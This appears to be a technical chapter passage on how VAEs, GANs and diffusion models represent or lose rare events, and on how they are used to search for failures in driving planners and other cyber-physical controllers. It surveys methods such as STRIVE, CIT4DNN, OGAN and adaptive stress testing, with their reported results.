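*An Introduction to Deep Generative Modeling* (2021) notes that the size of the gap between the evidence lower bound and log p_θ(x) cannot be determined in practice, because this would require the true posterior and p_θ(x). A tester can estimate p_θ(x) by averaging p_θ(x, z) / q_φ(z | x) over many draws from the encoder. This is importance sampling with the encoder as the proposal, so the estimate is least reliable where the encoder approximates the true posterior poorly.

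### How a VAE loses rare events

The encoder mostly fits common cases because they make up nearly all of the training data. For an unusual situation, it may return latents that the decoder turns into something more ordinary. The decoder then trains on the wrong latents for that situation, and the model assigns the situation less probability than it could.

Rare events can also disappear because the latents that the data occupy don't match the prior. Suppose the decoder produces the dangerous combination only where the first coordinate of z exceeds 6. A standard Gaussian exceeds 6 about once in a billion draws, so sampling from the prior makes the combination a thousand times rarer than its one-in-a-million frequency in the data. If the encoder's mean for the combination lies in that region, the KL term is at least 18 nats (half of 6 squared), but the combination is so rare that this adds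 only 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ nats to the average loss. The opposite mismatch can produce impossible cases, because the decoder has had no training where the prior puts probability but no recording has its latents.

The decoder can also average away unusual details. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance, maximising the reconstruction term means minimising squared error, so the best output for a given z is the mean of all the situations that share it. If one in a thousand lane changes with nearly the same latents includes a one-metre swerve, the best output has a swerve of one millimetre. Adding the decoder's Gaussian noise doesn't restore the swerve, because the noise is independent at each time step.

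### Adjusting the objective

Many VAEs minimise the squared reconstruction error plus β times the KL term. Setting β = 2σ² makes this equivalent to maximising the ELBO for a Gaussian decoder with variance σ². Changing β mostly changes how the model loses rare events. A small β lets the encoder keep unusual cases apart, so the decoder blurs them less, but their latents can drift away from the prior, and samples from the prior may then miss them. A large β pulls the latents towards the prior but leaves less room for unusual details.

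Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024), in *CIT4DNN*, trained three versions of a VAE on five image datasets. The first was a basic VAE. The second automatically balanced reconstruction against the prior. The third also had a second stage that brought the latents closer to the prior. The table gives k-nearest-neighbour coverage, which is the share of real test images with at least one generated image nearby.

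| Dola and colleagues: k-nearest-neighbour coverage | Basic | Automatic balance | Automatic balance and second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.145 | 0.756 | 0.751 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 0.322 | 0.518 | 0.574 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.452 | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Runway seen from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 0.003 | 0.807 | 0.897 |
| Simulated road (Udacity) | 0.059 | 0.183 | 0.274 |

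The balance accounted for most of the difference. The second stage added 0.03 to 0.09 on four datasets and nothing on the digits. Even with the best model, almost three quarters of the road images had no generated neighbour. The metric weights every test image equally, so very rare ones barely affect it.

A decoder built from linear layers and ReLU activations has a bounded slope, so with a Gaussian prior its output is light-tailed, for the same reason as a Lipschitz flow's. Heavy-tailed variants give extreme values more probability. The t³-VAE, for example, uses Student's t-distributions for the prior, encoder and decoder, and replaces the KL divergence with a divergence suited to them. This may help with very strong gusts, but the combination of glare, a wet road and a pedestrian is rare without any single quantity being extreme.

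### Do generated manoeuvres keep their frequencies?

Two studies of recorded driving, both with authors at Mercedes-Benz, tested whether a VAE reproduces how often events occur. In *Generation of Realistic Cut-In Maneuvers to Support Safety Assessment*, Kayatas, Bestle and colleagues (2023) trained a VAE with ten latent coordinates on over 8,000 cut-ins from German motorways, in which another car moves into the recording car's lane. They described each cut-in by lateral position and speed at 100 time points. The existing method fits each manoeuvre with an idealised curve of up to 20 parameters, which can't follow the irregular paths of real drivers.

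The latents did not match the prior. Several encoder outputs were clearly not Gaussian, and one looked like a mixture of two Gaussians. Kayatas and colleagues therefore fitted a smooth density to each encoder output and sampled from those densities instead of the prior. This corrects the mismatch in each coordinate, but because they fitted the coordinates separately, it loses any dependence between them. If two coordinates each take an unusual value in one manoeuvre out of a thousand, and always in the same manoeuvre, independent draws will produce the pair only once in a million.

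The lateral positions of the generated cut-ins closely matched those of the recorded ones in mean and variance over time, and in distribution during three one-second windows. For one recorded cut-in, the nearest generated path was also very similar. These checks mostly concern typical manoeuvres. An event rarer than about one in 2,700 has more than a 5% chance of being absent from 8,000 recordings, and adding or removing a few such events would hardly change a mean or a density curve. The decoder's last layer also confines every output to the range between the smallest and largest recorded values, so the model cannot generate a lateral position or speed more extreme than those in the data.

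Mammen, Kayatas and Bestle (2025), in *Generation of Multiple Types of Driving Scenarios with Variational Autoencoders*, extended the method to about 44,600 trajectories of six types: cut-ins, cut-outs (a car leaving the lane) and cut-throughs (a car crossing it), each to the left and to the right. They chose a VAE because their separate comparison of generative models had favoured it over adversarial networks. They trained one VAE on all six types, with an extra output that predicts the type. Its samples contained the six types in nearly the same proportions as the data, although the training objective does not directly enforce this.

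This is good evidence that a VAE can preserve the proportions of common events. A type that made up only 1% of the data would still contribute about 450 examples, but an event with probability 10⁻⁶ would almost certainly be missing. Mammen and colleagues' stated limitations include the need for more varied and rare training data and the lack of physical constraints on the generated paths. Neither study ran a driving system on the generated manoeuvres, so neither shows whether the VAE preserves a failure rate.

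### Searching the latent space for collisions

A VAE that almost never generates a rare situation can still be useful if the tester searches its latent space instead of sampling at random. This space has few dimensions, a differentiable decoder supplies gradients, and the prior gives a rough score for plausibility. The search can reach situations that are improbable under the prior, provided the decoder still renders them properly. *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* introduced a method of this kind, SINVAD, for image classifiers and found that the images its VAE produces agree well with what people consider realistic.

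STRIVE, the method of Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, searches for traffic in which a driving planner crashes. Its VAE takes two seconds of recorded traffic and a map, and predicts the next six seconds for every car and truck. Each vehicle has its own latent vector of 32 numbers, with a Gaussian prior that depends on the map and the recorded motion. The decoder outputs accelerations and passes them through a simple model of vehicle motion, so that even unlikely latents give paths a vehicle could physically drive. The training loss gives the KL term a weight of only 0.004. The search then runs as follows:

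1. Encode a recorded scene, then adjust the latents by gradient descent until the decoded traffic matches the recording. This also corrects encoder errors on unusual scenes.
2. Decode the latents, run the planner among the resulting traffic and record the path it takes.
3. Adjust a latent vector for the planner's own car until the VAE predicts that path. The prediction supplies gradients, which the planner itself may not.
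4. Adjust the other vehicles' latents to bring one of them closer to the planner's car. Penalties discourage unlikely latents, large departures from the recorded scene, other collisions and driving off the road.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat 200 times. The penalty for unlikely latents is

−(1/N) · Σ wᵢ · log p_θ(zᵢ | past, map),

where N is the number of other vehicles. The weight wᵢ is close to 1 for vehicles far from the planner's car and falls to 0.005 for one about to hit it. Rempe and colleagues relaxed the penalty in this way because the training data contain no collisions, and a strong penalty made collisions hard to produce. As a result, the method is least strict about plausibility for the vehicle that causes the crash.

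A final optimisation searches for a path that would have avoided the collision, and STRIVE discards the scenario if the search fails. The search uses the other vehicles' future paths, so a planner reacting in real time might not be able to avoid the same collision.

Rempe and colleagues started from 1,200 recorded scenes and kept fewer than 500 in which a collision looked feasible. A rule-based planner crashed in 1.2% of the unmodified scenes and in 27.4% after the search, and 86.8% of those crashes were avoidable. The search took six to seven minutes for a scene with ten vehicles. They also optimised the accelerations of a single attacking car without the VAE, against a planner that replays a recorded path. In the 139 scenes where both methods caused a crash, STRIVE's attacker accelerated about half as hard (0.98 against 2.00 m/s²) and left the drivable area less often (10.8% against 16.5%).

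They also removed parts of the objective. The last column below is the negative log-density of the colliding vehicle's latents under the prior, where lower values mean more plausible under the model.

| Rempe and colleagues: rule-based planner | Scenes with a crash | Avoidable crashes | Negative log-density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 27.4% | 86.8% | 556 |
| No penalty for unlikely latents | 27.2% | 83.9% | 572 |
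| No penalty for leaving the recorded scene | 34.6% | 80.1% | 612 |
| Same, with equal latent penalties for all vehicles | 30.5% | 76.1% | 110 |

The last two rows suggest that relaxing the penalty was less necessary than Rempe and colleagues thought. Treating the attacker like every other vehicle lowered the crash rate by about four percentage points and made the attacker's latents far more probable. The rows cover different sets of crashes, but the densities follow the same pattern in the 33 scenes where every version caused a crash. Removing the latent penalty barely changed the crash rate, although attackers left the drivable area more often (19.1% against 13.3%). Much of the realism must therefore come from the decoder and the other penalties.

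Many of the crashes were head-on, and the planner could not avoid them because it could not change lanes. Tuning the planner on generated scenarios as well as ordinary ones reduced its crash rate on held-out generated scenarios from 68.6% to 51.4%, but raised it on ordinary driving from 4.6% to 6.0%. STRIVE doesn't estimate how often these crashes would happen on the road. Researchers have since used it as a baseline for newer generators, including Flow-VAE (2026).

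### Covering combinations of latent values

STRIVE follows gradients from one recorded scene at a time and may keep finding similar crashes. CIT4DNN, by Dola and colleagues, spreads its tests systematically over the latent space. It divides each latent coordinate into 20 intervals of equal probability under the prior, then chooses tests so that, for any three coordinates, every feasible combination of their intervals occurs at least once. For handwritten digits, the latent space has nine coordinates, which gives 84 sets of three with 8,000 interval combinations each, or 672,000 in total. Each test covers 84 combinations, one from each set, so 14,658 tests were enough.

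CIT4DNN generates rare cases by choosing latent vectors z at unusual distances from the centre of the latent space. In many dimensions, nearly all draws from a standard Gaussian lie at similar distances from the centre. CIT4DNN selects distances outside the range that holds 99.99% of draws but inside the range that holds 99.9999%, and a constraint solver moves each test into that region. Vectors unusually close to the centre also count as rare, although the prior density is highest there.

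Random sampling lands in this region about once in 10,000 draws. In an hour, it drew 0.5 to 1.7 billion latent vectors per dataset and still missed 3% to 15% of the combinations, while CIT4DNN covered all of them in one to eight minutes.

Three of the five datasets test image classifiers, and the other two test networks that output an aircraft's heading or a car's steering angle from a single image. Dola and colleagues did not let any network steer, so a wrong output had no consequences. They counted a fault when two networks trained on the same data disagreed. For headings and steering angles, disagreement meant that the outputs had opposite signs and differed by more than 5% of the output range. The percentages below are calculated from their counts of tests and faults.

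| Dola and colleagues: tests with a fault | Normal region (99% of the prior) | Rare region |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| Clothing | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| House numbers | 18.6% | 24.6% |
| Aircraft heading | 12.9% | 17.0% |
| Steering angle | 6.0% | 6.0% |

*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) objects that CIT4DNN targets rare inputs rather than the network's weaknesses, so its tests may not expose any. The table supports this objection for steering, where rare inputs were no more likely to cause a fault. For digits they were almost four times as likely, but some of those faults may come from invalid images, since two networks can easily disagree about an image that isn't a digit. Dola and colleagues measured realism only in the normal region, and they expect images to stop resembling the training data at some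 distance from the centre.

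## Generators trained by a game

Testers use "adversarial" for two kinds of training. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator is rewarded for realism and trained against a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish generated situations from recorded ones. In adversarial testing, the generator is trained against the controller and rewarded for causing failures.

### A generator against a discriminator

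Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, train two networks together. The generator G turns a random latent vector z into a situation G(z). The discriminator D takes a situation and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the situation is a recording. D tries to maximise the following quantity and G tries to minimise it:

V(G, D) = average of log D(x) over recordings + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over latent vectors.

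Each round of training first updates D with one or more gradient steps on a small batch of recordings and a small batch of generated situations, then draws new latent vectors and updates G. Early in training, D classifies G's crude samples as generated with near certainty, so log(1 − D(G(z))) gives G almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest training G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead.

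Write p_G(x) for the density of generated situations. For a fixed generator, each x contributes p(x) log D(x) + p_G(x) log(1 − D(x)) to the objective. This is largest when

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + p_G(x)).

Substituting D* into the objective gives

V(G, D*) = −ln 4 + 2 · JS(p, p_G),

where JS(p, p_G) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(p_G ‖ m) is the Jensen–Shannon divergence and m is the average of the two densities. The divergence is zero only if p_G equals p. With unlimited networks, unlimited data and a perfect discriminator at every step, the generator would therefore learn the whole operating distribution, including its rare events.

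### What dropping a rare event costs

Forward KL divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that occurs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the Jensen–Shannon divergence is always finite. It compares the data and model distributions each with their average, which is never less than half of either, so the logarithm of the ratio never exceeds ln 2.

Suppose that a generator never produces the combination of glare, a wet road and a hidden pedestrian, which has probability 10⁻⁶, and gets the relative probabilities of everything else right. The divergence is then about

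½ · 10⁻⁶ · ln 2 ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ nats.

Under maximum likelihood, merely making the combination a thousand times too rare incurs a penalty of 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ nats, 17 times the GAN's. Both penalties are tiny, but only the likelihood penalty keeps growing as the model's probability approaches zero.

Training on small batches weakens the signal further. With 64 recordings in a batch, the combination appears about once in 15,600 batches, or about six times in a run of 100,000. It appears just as rarely in likelihood training with the same batch size, but there each recording of it acts directly on the model. If the model makes the combination a thousand times too rare, the loss on that recording is 6.9 nats higher than it should be. In a GAN, the recording acts only on the discriminator. If the discriminator outputs ½ for the recording, learning to recognise it can lower the discriminator's loss by at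 most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and the next few thousand batches may undo the change.

A discriminator D that recognises the missing combination may still not help the generator, because the generator's gradient comes from D's output at the situations it generates. If none of these is near the missing combination, a high value of D there has no effect on the generator unless D also increases from the generated situations towards it.

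Mode collapse can remove common events as well as rare ones. If D stays fixed, the generator's best response is to map every z to the one situation that D scores as most realistic. The samples stay varied only if D is updated repeatedly, which lowers its output wherever generated situations cluster. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that training G too much without updating D can lead to "the Helvetica scenario", where G maps too many values of z to the same x. For example, a GAN fitted to the failures of a balanced pendulum could produce only falls to the left.

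### Discriminators of limited size

The Jensen–Shannon result assumes that D can be any function. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, studied what a generator has achieved when it fools a discriminator of limited size. They define the neural net distance between two distributions as the largest difference in average output that any discriminator in a given class can produce between them:

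d(μ, ν) = max over D of | average of D under μ − average of D under ν |.

For discriminators with k parameters, on the order of k · log(k/ε)/ε² samples are enough to estimate this distance to within ε. The constants depend on how sensitive the networks are to their parameters. The proof works because a network of limited size can represent only so many substantially different discriminators, and with enough samples, the sample average of every one of them is close to its true average.

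This also means that a generator can succeed by memorising recordings. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), a review, states that a discriminator with k parameters cannot distinguish the data distribution from one with only about k/ε² distinct samples, up to logarithmic factors. A list of that many recordings lies within about ε of the full distribution in neural net distance, so a generator that only replays the list fools every discriminator in the class to within that error. With 10,000 parameters and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the list has a million recordings and could easily lack the one-in-a-million combination.

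The combination is also so rare that omitting it has little effect on the average output of a discriminator of any size. If the generator is otherwise correct, that average changes by at most 10⁻⁶ for outputs between 0 and 1. The theorem requires more than k × 10¹² samples to guarantee an error that small, although fewer might be enough in a particular case.

Unlimited discriminators bring a different problem, which Arora and colleagues illustrate with samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian. Unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension, the samples stay far from the Gaussian that produced them, and their Jensen–Shannon divergence from it is ln 2, the largest possible value. Two sets of samples from the same distribution can therefore look far apart, and a generator that has memorised its training data looks perfect.

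These results prove that a GAN can lose most of a distribution without any sign in its training loss, but not that every GAN does. *Distribution Approximation and Statistical Estimation Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) describes later work in which a small neural net distance implies that the distributions are close, in examples where some generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly. A tester can also check whether a trained generator produces only a small number of distinct outputs by using the birthday test, which looks for near-duplicates among its samples.

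### The Wasserstein version

A Wasserstein GAN replaces the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. An equivalent definition is

W(p, p_G) = max over f of [ average of f under p − average of f under p_G ],

where f can be any function whose slope never exceeds 1. A network called the critic plays the part of f, and its output is a score instead of a probability.

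Replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein distance helps most when generated and recorded situations don't overlap. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then ln 2 however far apart they are, so it provides no gradient for moving them closer. The Wasserstein distance falls steadily as they approach each other. Unlike likelihood, it also grows with how far misplaced probability lies from real scenes.

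If the generator omits the combination of glare, a wet road and a pedestrian, the penalty is that combination's probability times its distance from the situations that replace it. With a probability of 10⁻⁶ and a distance of 10 units, the penalty is 10⁻⁵. Omitting a failure mode far from ordinary traffic therefore carries a larger penalty than omitting one close to it, but the penalty is still proportional to the failure mode's probability. Because the distance is measured between situations, a small change counts as small even if it makes the controller crash. In practice the critic is also a network of limited size, so Arora and colleagues' theorem applies to it too.

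### Working without a density

A GAN produces samples but cannot compute their density, p_G(x). Often this density does not exist, because a generator that turns ten latent numbers into a situation of 1,200 numbers can only reach a thin surface in the space of situations, and almost every situation lies off that surface.

A tester can use a GAN in place of p(x) when a method needs only samples, as Uesato and colleagues' failure search does. But the tester cannot compute importance weights, rank the failures by probability, or use the likelihood of held-out recordings to look for cases the GAN omits.

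Goodfellow and colleagues estimated the generator's density by placing a small Gaussian on each generated sample and averaging the Gaussians. They acknowledge that the estimates vary a lot and are poor in high dimensions. For a situation unlike any of the samples, the estimate depends only on the far tails of the Gaussians.

At its optimum, a GAN's discriminator gives the importance weight for using the GAN as a proposal, because D*(x)/(1 − D*(x)) equals p(x)/p_G(x). But the weights that matter most correspond to outputs very close to 1. A weight of 100 corresponds to an output of 0.990 and a weight of 1,000 to 0.999, so an error of less than 0.01 can change the weight tenfold. The discriminator's training data also contains very few examples of the rare situations that would need these weights.

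### Restoring the extremes

Two GAN variants are designed to produce more extreme samples. *ExGAN* (Bhatia, Jain and Hooi, 2020) uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the far tails of distributions. For many distributions, the amount by which a value exceeds a high threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution, which has one parameter for scale and one for the heaviness of the tail. Fitting this distribution to moderately extreme data gives an estimate of how rare still larger values are.

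A user of ExGAN chooses an extremeness probability τ and gets samples of that rarity. Drawing ordinary samples until one is extreme enough takes time proportional to 1/τ, or about a million draws for τ = 10⁻⁶, while ExGAN's sampling time does not depend on τ. Bhatia and colleagues tested it on United States rainfall records and judged the results realistic by eye and by quantitative measures. However, there are fewer real examples to compare with the more extreme samples.

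ExGAN needs a single number that measures how extreme a situation is. Total rainfall is a natural choice for weather, but a rare combination of ordinary conditions has no such number. Bhatia and colleagues didn't test a controller, so we don't know whether ExGAN can find failures.

*Pareto GAN* (2021) points out that a GAN's design fixes how its tails behave, whatever the data look like. As with flows, a generator with a bounded slope and a Gaussian latent vector can produce only light tails. *Pareto GAN* changes the generator so that it can produce heavy tails, and changes the training loss because some common losses work badly on heavy-tailed data. The Wasserstein distance, for instance, is infinite when the generator's output has a finite mean but the data have a tail so heavy that their mean doesn't exist.

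This kind of generator could produce gusts or sensor errors as large as real ones, where an ordinary GAN's would be too small, but it wouldn't necessarily help with rare combinations.

### A generator against the controller

Adaptive stress testing drops the discriminator and trains an agent to make the controller fail. As *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes, the agent controls a simulated environment by choosing a disturbance at each time step, such as a sensor error or a pedestrian's acceleration. The simulator applies the disturbance, the controller responds, and the simulator returns the probability of the disturbance and whether a failure has occurred. The method doesn't need access to the internals of the simulator or the controller.

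If x = (x₁, …, x_T) is the sequence of disturbances, the agent tries to solve

maximise p(x) subject to x leading to failure.

The reward turns this constrained problem into a reinforcement learning problem. Each disturbance adds its log-probability to the reward, and these terms sum to log p(x) over a run. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes the standard version, in which a failure receives a constant bonus, usually zero, and a run that ends without a failure receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, such as the smallest gap between car and pedestrian.

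The penalty guides the agent's search. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that without such guidance, an agent rewarded for likely disturbances may learn to choose only likely ones and never find a failure. They replaced the usual learning algorithm with go-explore, which was designed for problems where rewards don't guide exploration. It found failures without using the distance between car and pedestrian, in simulated pedestrian-crossing scenarios that other reinforcement-learning methods couldn't solve.

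*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports the method's best-known application, a test of a prototype of ACAS X, which warns pilots of impending collisions with other aircraft. The search found several categories of near mid-air collision, which the researchers reported to the ACAS X team. They also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, did not, and the results contributed to the case for certifying ACAS X. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) later applied the method to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning identified more probable failures than tree search did, and did so more efficiently.

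The objective favours a single failure mode because it depends only on the height of p(x) at one failing sequence. Suppose the pendulum's most likely fall to the left is 1% more probable than its most likely fall to the right. An agent that solves the problem perfectly will always choose the fall to the left, although the two modes are nearly equal in the failure distribution. The chosen mode can even contain much less probability than another. In ten dimensions, a mode twice as high as another but half as wide in every direction contains only 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/512, as much probability.

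Adding the entropy of the agent's output to the reward would correct the objective. The best agent would then sample from the failure distribution, because spreading its choices over a broad mode would yield more reward than repeating one sequence. That agent would still be hard to find when the modes are far apart. An imperfect or repeated search can also find several modes without this correction, as the ACAS X study did. Later experiments with diffusion models measured how much of the failure distribution adaptive stress testing reaches.

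### Rewarding hard but solvable situations

An adversary that isn't limited to plausible scenarios can make any controller fail by creating an impossible task, such as avoiding a pedestrian who appears half a metre in front of a fast car. Such a failure doesn't reveal a flaw that engineers could fix. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduces PAIRED, a method that avoids this problem by rewarding the adversary for regret, the difference between the best payoff achievable in an environment and the payoff of the agent under test.

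Because nobody knows the best achievable payoff, PAIRED trains a second agent to approximate it:

1. An environment adversary chooses the parameters of an environment.
2. The agent under test, called the protagonist, and the second agent, called the antagonist, each make several attempts in that environment.
3. The regret is the antagonist's payoff minus the protagonist's. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase it, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

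Suppose each agent's reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Both agents get 0 on an impossible task and 1 on an easy one, so the adversary gets no reward in either case. If the antagonist succeeds in 90% of attempts and the protagonist in 20%, the regret is 0.7. The adversary therefore looks for tasks that the antagonist can do and the protagonist can't. STRIVE, the crash generator of Rempe and colleagues, gets a similar result by discarding unavoidable collisions after the search.

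PAIRED is designed to train the protagonist, but a tester could keep a finished controller fixed in that role and train only the antagonist and the adversary. If the antagonist also failed on a solvable task, the task would look impossible, so the test would miss any weakness the two agents share. Regret also contains no p(x), so the adversary may generate solvable situations that never occur. An adversary that maximises average regret can also settle on one weakness, just as adaptive stress testing can settle on one likely failure.

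### Searching for violations with OGAN

*Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2023) presents OGAN, a GAN-inspired method for finding violations of formal safety requirements. The tested systems are deterministic, and their inputs are either short lists of numbers or signals that change value at fixed intervals. A formula states the requirement, for example that a car's speed stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds. OGAN uses the formula to compute a robustness score between 0 and 1, which is 0 for a violation and small for a near miss.

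Although OGAN has a network called a discriminator, it doesn't judge realism. It predicts the robustness score of an input, much like the failure predictor of Uesato and colleagues, and the generator learns to produce inputs with a predicted score of 0. In a typical search, OGAN works as follows:

1. Run 75 random inputs and record their scores.
2. Train a new discriminator on all the scores so far.
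3. Train a new generator against the discriminator.
4. Sample candidates from the generator until one has a low enough predicted score, relaxing the threshold after each candidate.
5. Run that candidate, add its score to the data, and return to step 2.

Peltomäki and Porres compared OGAN with random testing on 14 requirements, most of them from the ARCH-COMP competition for falsification tools. They repeated each search 50 times, with up to 300 tests per search. The table shows a selection.

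| Peltomäki and Porres: searches that found a violation | Random testing | OGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Car transmission: speed below 120 for 20 seconds | 0% | 82% |
| Car transmission: speed must not stay between 50 and 60 | 12% | 48% |
| Pacemaker: number of beats within limits | 32% | 92% |
| F-16: no collision with the ground | 0% | 36% |
| Levitating magnet: tolerance 0.03 | 86% | 98% |
| Levitating magnet: tolerance 0.04 | 0% | 24% |
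| Line of five cars: gap between the last two | 0% | 0% |

Only the magnet has a neural network controller, so the results are only weak evidence about learned controllers in particular. Other tools did better on some requirements. Two found a violation of the second transmission requirement in every search. In a comparison with 1,500 tests per search, the tool ATheNA found the F-16 collision in all ten searches and OGAN found it in seven, though ATheNA used scores that people had designed for each problem.

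Training the discriminator on tests chosen by the generator made a large difference for some requirements. When Peltomäki and Porres used only random tests instead, the success rate on the second transmission requirement fell from 48% to 4%, while the rate on the first rose slightly, from 82% to 90%.

When the simulator is fast, OGAN also spends most of its time training networks. An F-16 simulation takes about 0.09 seconds, and OGAN's training adds 1.2 seconds per test. An average OGAN search takes 334 seconds, in which random testing could run about 4,000 simulations. In the researchers' later work, random testing found three F-16 failures in 75,000 runs, so 4,000 runs would have about a 15% chance of finding one. OGAN's 36% is still better, but its advantage is much smaller than it appears in the table.

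OGAN's stated target is a uniform distribution over all failing inputs. Its loss doesn't enforce this, since a generator that always produced the same failing input would score perfectly. Peltomäki and Porres acknowledge that the generator's tests are often similar, which doesn't matter if the tester needs only one failure. An earlier study, *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022), found that training a separate GAN for each requirement worked better than training one GAN for all of them. This prevents one type of violation from crowding out the others, but only if the tester has already written a requirement for each type.

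### WOGAN and varied failures

A later algorithm, WOGAN, is designed to find many different failures. In *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems*, Peltomäki and Porres (2024) train a Wasserstein GAN on the most dangerous tests found so far. At first, the training data come mostly from the half of the tests with the lowest robustness scores, and by the end mostly from the lowest tenth. The critic therefore rewards resemblance to dangerous tests rather than to ordinary operation. A separate network predicts robustness and filters the generator's samples.

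Each generator was trained with 1,500 tests, or 300 for the road-driving problems, and then produced the same number of tests. Diversity is the number of groups of similar tests divided by the number of tests. The table also gives the upper quartile of the robustness scores, which is lower when more of the tests are dangerous.

| Peltomäki and Porres | Diversity: random | Diversity: WOGAN | Upper quartile: random | Upper quartile: WOGAN |
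|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission: speed below 120 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.445 | 0.130 |
| F-16 | 0.922 | 0.520 | 0.113 | 0.066 |
| Magnet: tolerance 0.04 | 0.996 | 0.576 | 0.488 | 0.204 |
| Simulated road with five bends | 0.166 | 0.131 | 0.905 | 0.681 |

The generators did not collapse to a few tests. Some loss of diversity is unavoidable because dangerous inputs fill only part of the input space. But these scores cover all the generated tests, most of which may be near misses. For the transmission's speed limit, the lower quartile was 0.099, so more than three quarters of the generated tests were not failures.

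The filter accounts for much of the reduction in robustness scores. On another transmission requirement, the upper quartile was 0.892 for random tests, 0.655 for the generator alone and 0.086 with the filter. On a fuel-control requirement, however, the generator alone found a failure in 96% of samples, while the generator with the filter did worse than random testing because the predictions were inaccurate for inputs close to failure.

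Peltomäki and Porres report that WOGAN's failures had a diversity score 107.5 times that of random testing on one transmission requirement and 2.3 times on the magnet with tolerance 0.03. The first figure doesn't fit their definition, under which a score cannot exceed 1 and random testing would score close to 1 whenever it found a failure. The score was presumably calculated by counting groups of similar failures without dividing by the number of failures. If so, WOGAN found far more distinct failures than random testing did. On the F-16, however, it did slightly worse than random testing, which found a failure in only 3 of 50 samples of 1,500 tests.

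Like OGAN, WOGAN is designed to sample failing inputs uniformly, so likely failures get no more weight than unlikely ones. A tester who knows the input distribution p(x) can rank the failures by likelihood afterwards, but also needs the generator's density to estimate the failure rate from them.

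## Diffusion and flow-matching models

A diffusion model learns by regression rather than adversarial training. Noise is added to recorded situations, and a network learns to remove it. In flow matching, a closely related method, the network learns a velocity field that moves noise samples to data samples. Both methods can generate test cases directly, and many of the video simulators that developers now use to test driving and robot policies are built on them.

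### Adding noise and removing it

In the version that Delecki and colleagues use, noising takes K steps. Each step shrinks the situation slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise:

xₖ = √(1 − βₖ) · xₖ₋₁ + √βₖ · εₖ.

Here x₀ is the original situation, the βₖ are small numbers fixed in advance, and εₖ is fresh noise from a standard Gaussian. After the last step, x_K is close to a standard Gaussian whatever x₀ was. The steps combine into one formula, xₖ = √aₖ · x₀ + √(1 − aₖ) · ε, where aₖ is the product of the factors (1 − βⱼ) up to step k, so training can compute xₖ at any noise level directly from x₀.

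Training picks a recording and a step k at random, computes xₖ, and has the network estimate x₀ from xₖ and k. The loss is the squared error of the estimate. To generate a new situation, the model starts with pure noise and works backwards. At each step it uses the network's estimate to compute a slightly less noisy version, then adds a small amount of fresh noise.

A network trained to minimise squared error outputs an average, which is why a VAE decoder shrank a one-metre swerve that occurred in one of a thousand lane changes to a millimetre. A diffusion model also averages, but mainly while the noise is strong. The swerve can be described by a single number, 1 metre if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. When the added noise has a standard deviation of 1 metre, the best estimate from a noisy value of 0 is 0.6 millimetres. When the standard deviation has fallen to 0.1 metres, the best estimate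 is almost 0 for noisy values below 0.5 metres and almost 1 metre for values above 0.65 metres, so the sample ends up with the whole swerve or none of it. A perfect network would produce the swerve in one sample out of a thousand.

A trained network may still ignore the swerve, because always outputting 0 raises its average squared error at low noise by only about 0.001 square metres. For a swerve that happens once in a million lane changes, the increase is a thousand times smaller. The penalty for missing a rare event is proportional to its probability, as with the other objectives.

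### The bound behind the training loss

The squared error comes from an evidence lower bound. As Pandey, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models*, write it, training minimises the average of

KL(q(x_K | x₀) ‖ p(x_K)) + Σ KL(q(xₖ₋₁ | xₖ, x₀) ‖ p_θ(xₖ₋₁ | xₖ)) − log p_θ(x₀ | x₁),

where q is the noising process, p_θ is the model's denoising process, and the sum runs over steps 2 to K. This is the negative of the ELBO. The first term measures how far a fully noised situation is from the Gaussian that generation starts with. It has nothing to learn and is close to zero. Each term in the sum compares the model's denoising step with the best possible step for someone who already knows x₀. Both steps are Gaussian, and if they share a fixed variance s², the divergence between them is the squared distance between their means divided by 2s². Implementations often change the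 weights of these terms to make training work better, in which case the loss is no longer exactly the bound.

A diffusion model is a kind of VAE whose latent variables are noisy versions of the data and whose encoder is a fixed noising process. Fixing the encoder removes one way a VAE loses rare events. A learned encoder can put unusual situations in a region of latent space that the prior almost never samples, whereas the noising process turns every situation into nearly the same Gaussian. The variational bound on the likelihood can still be loose for a rare situation, because the network may denoise it badly.

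### Flow matching

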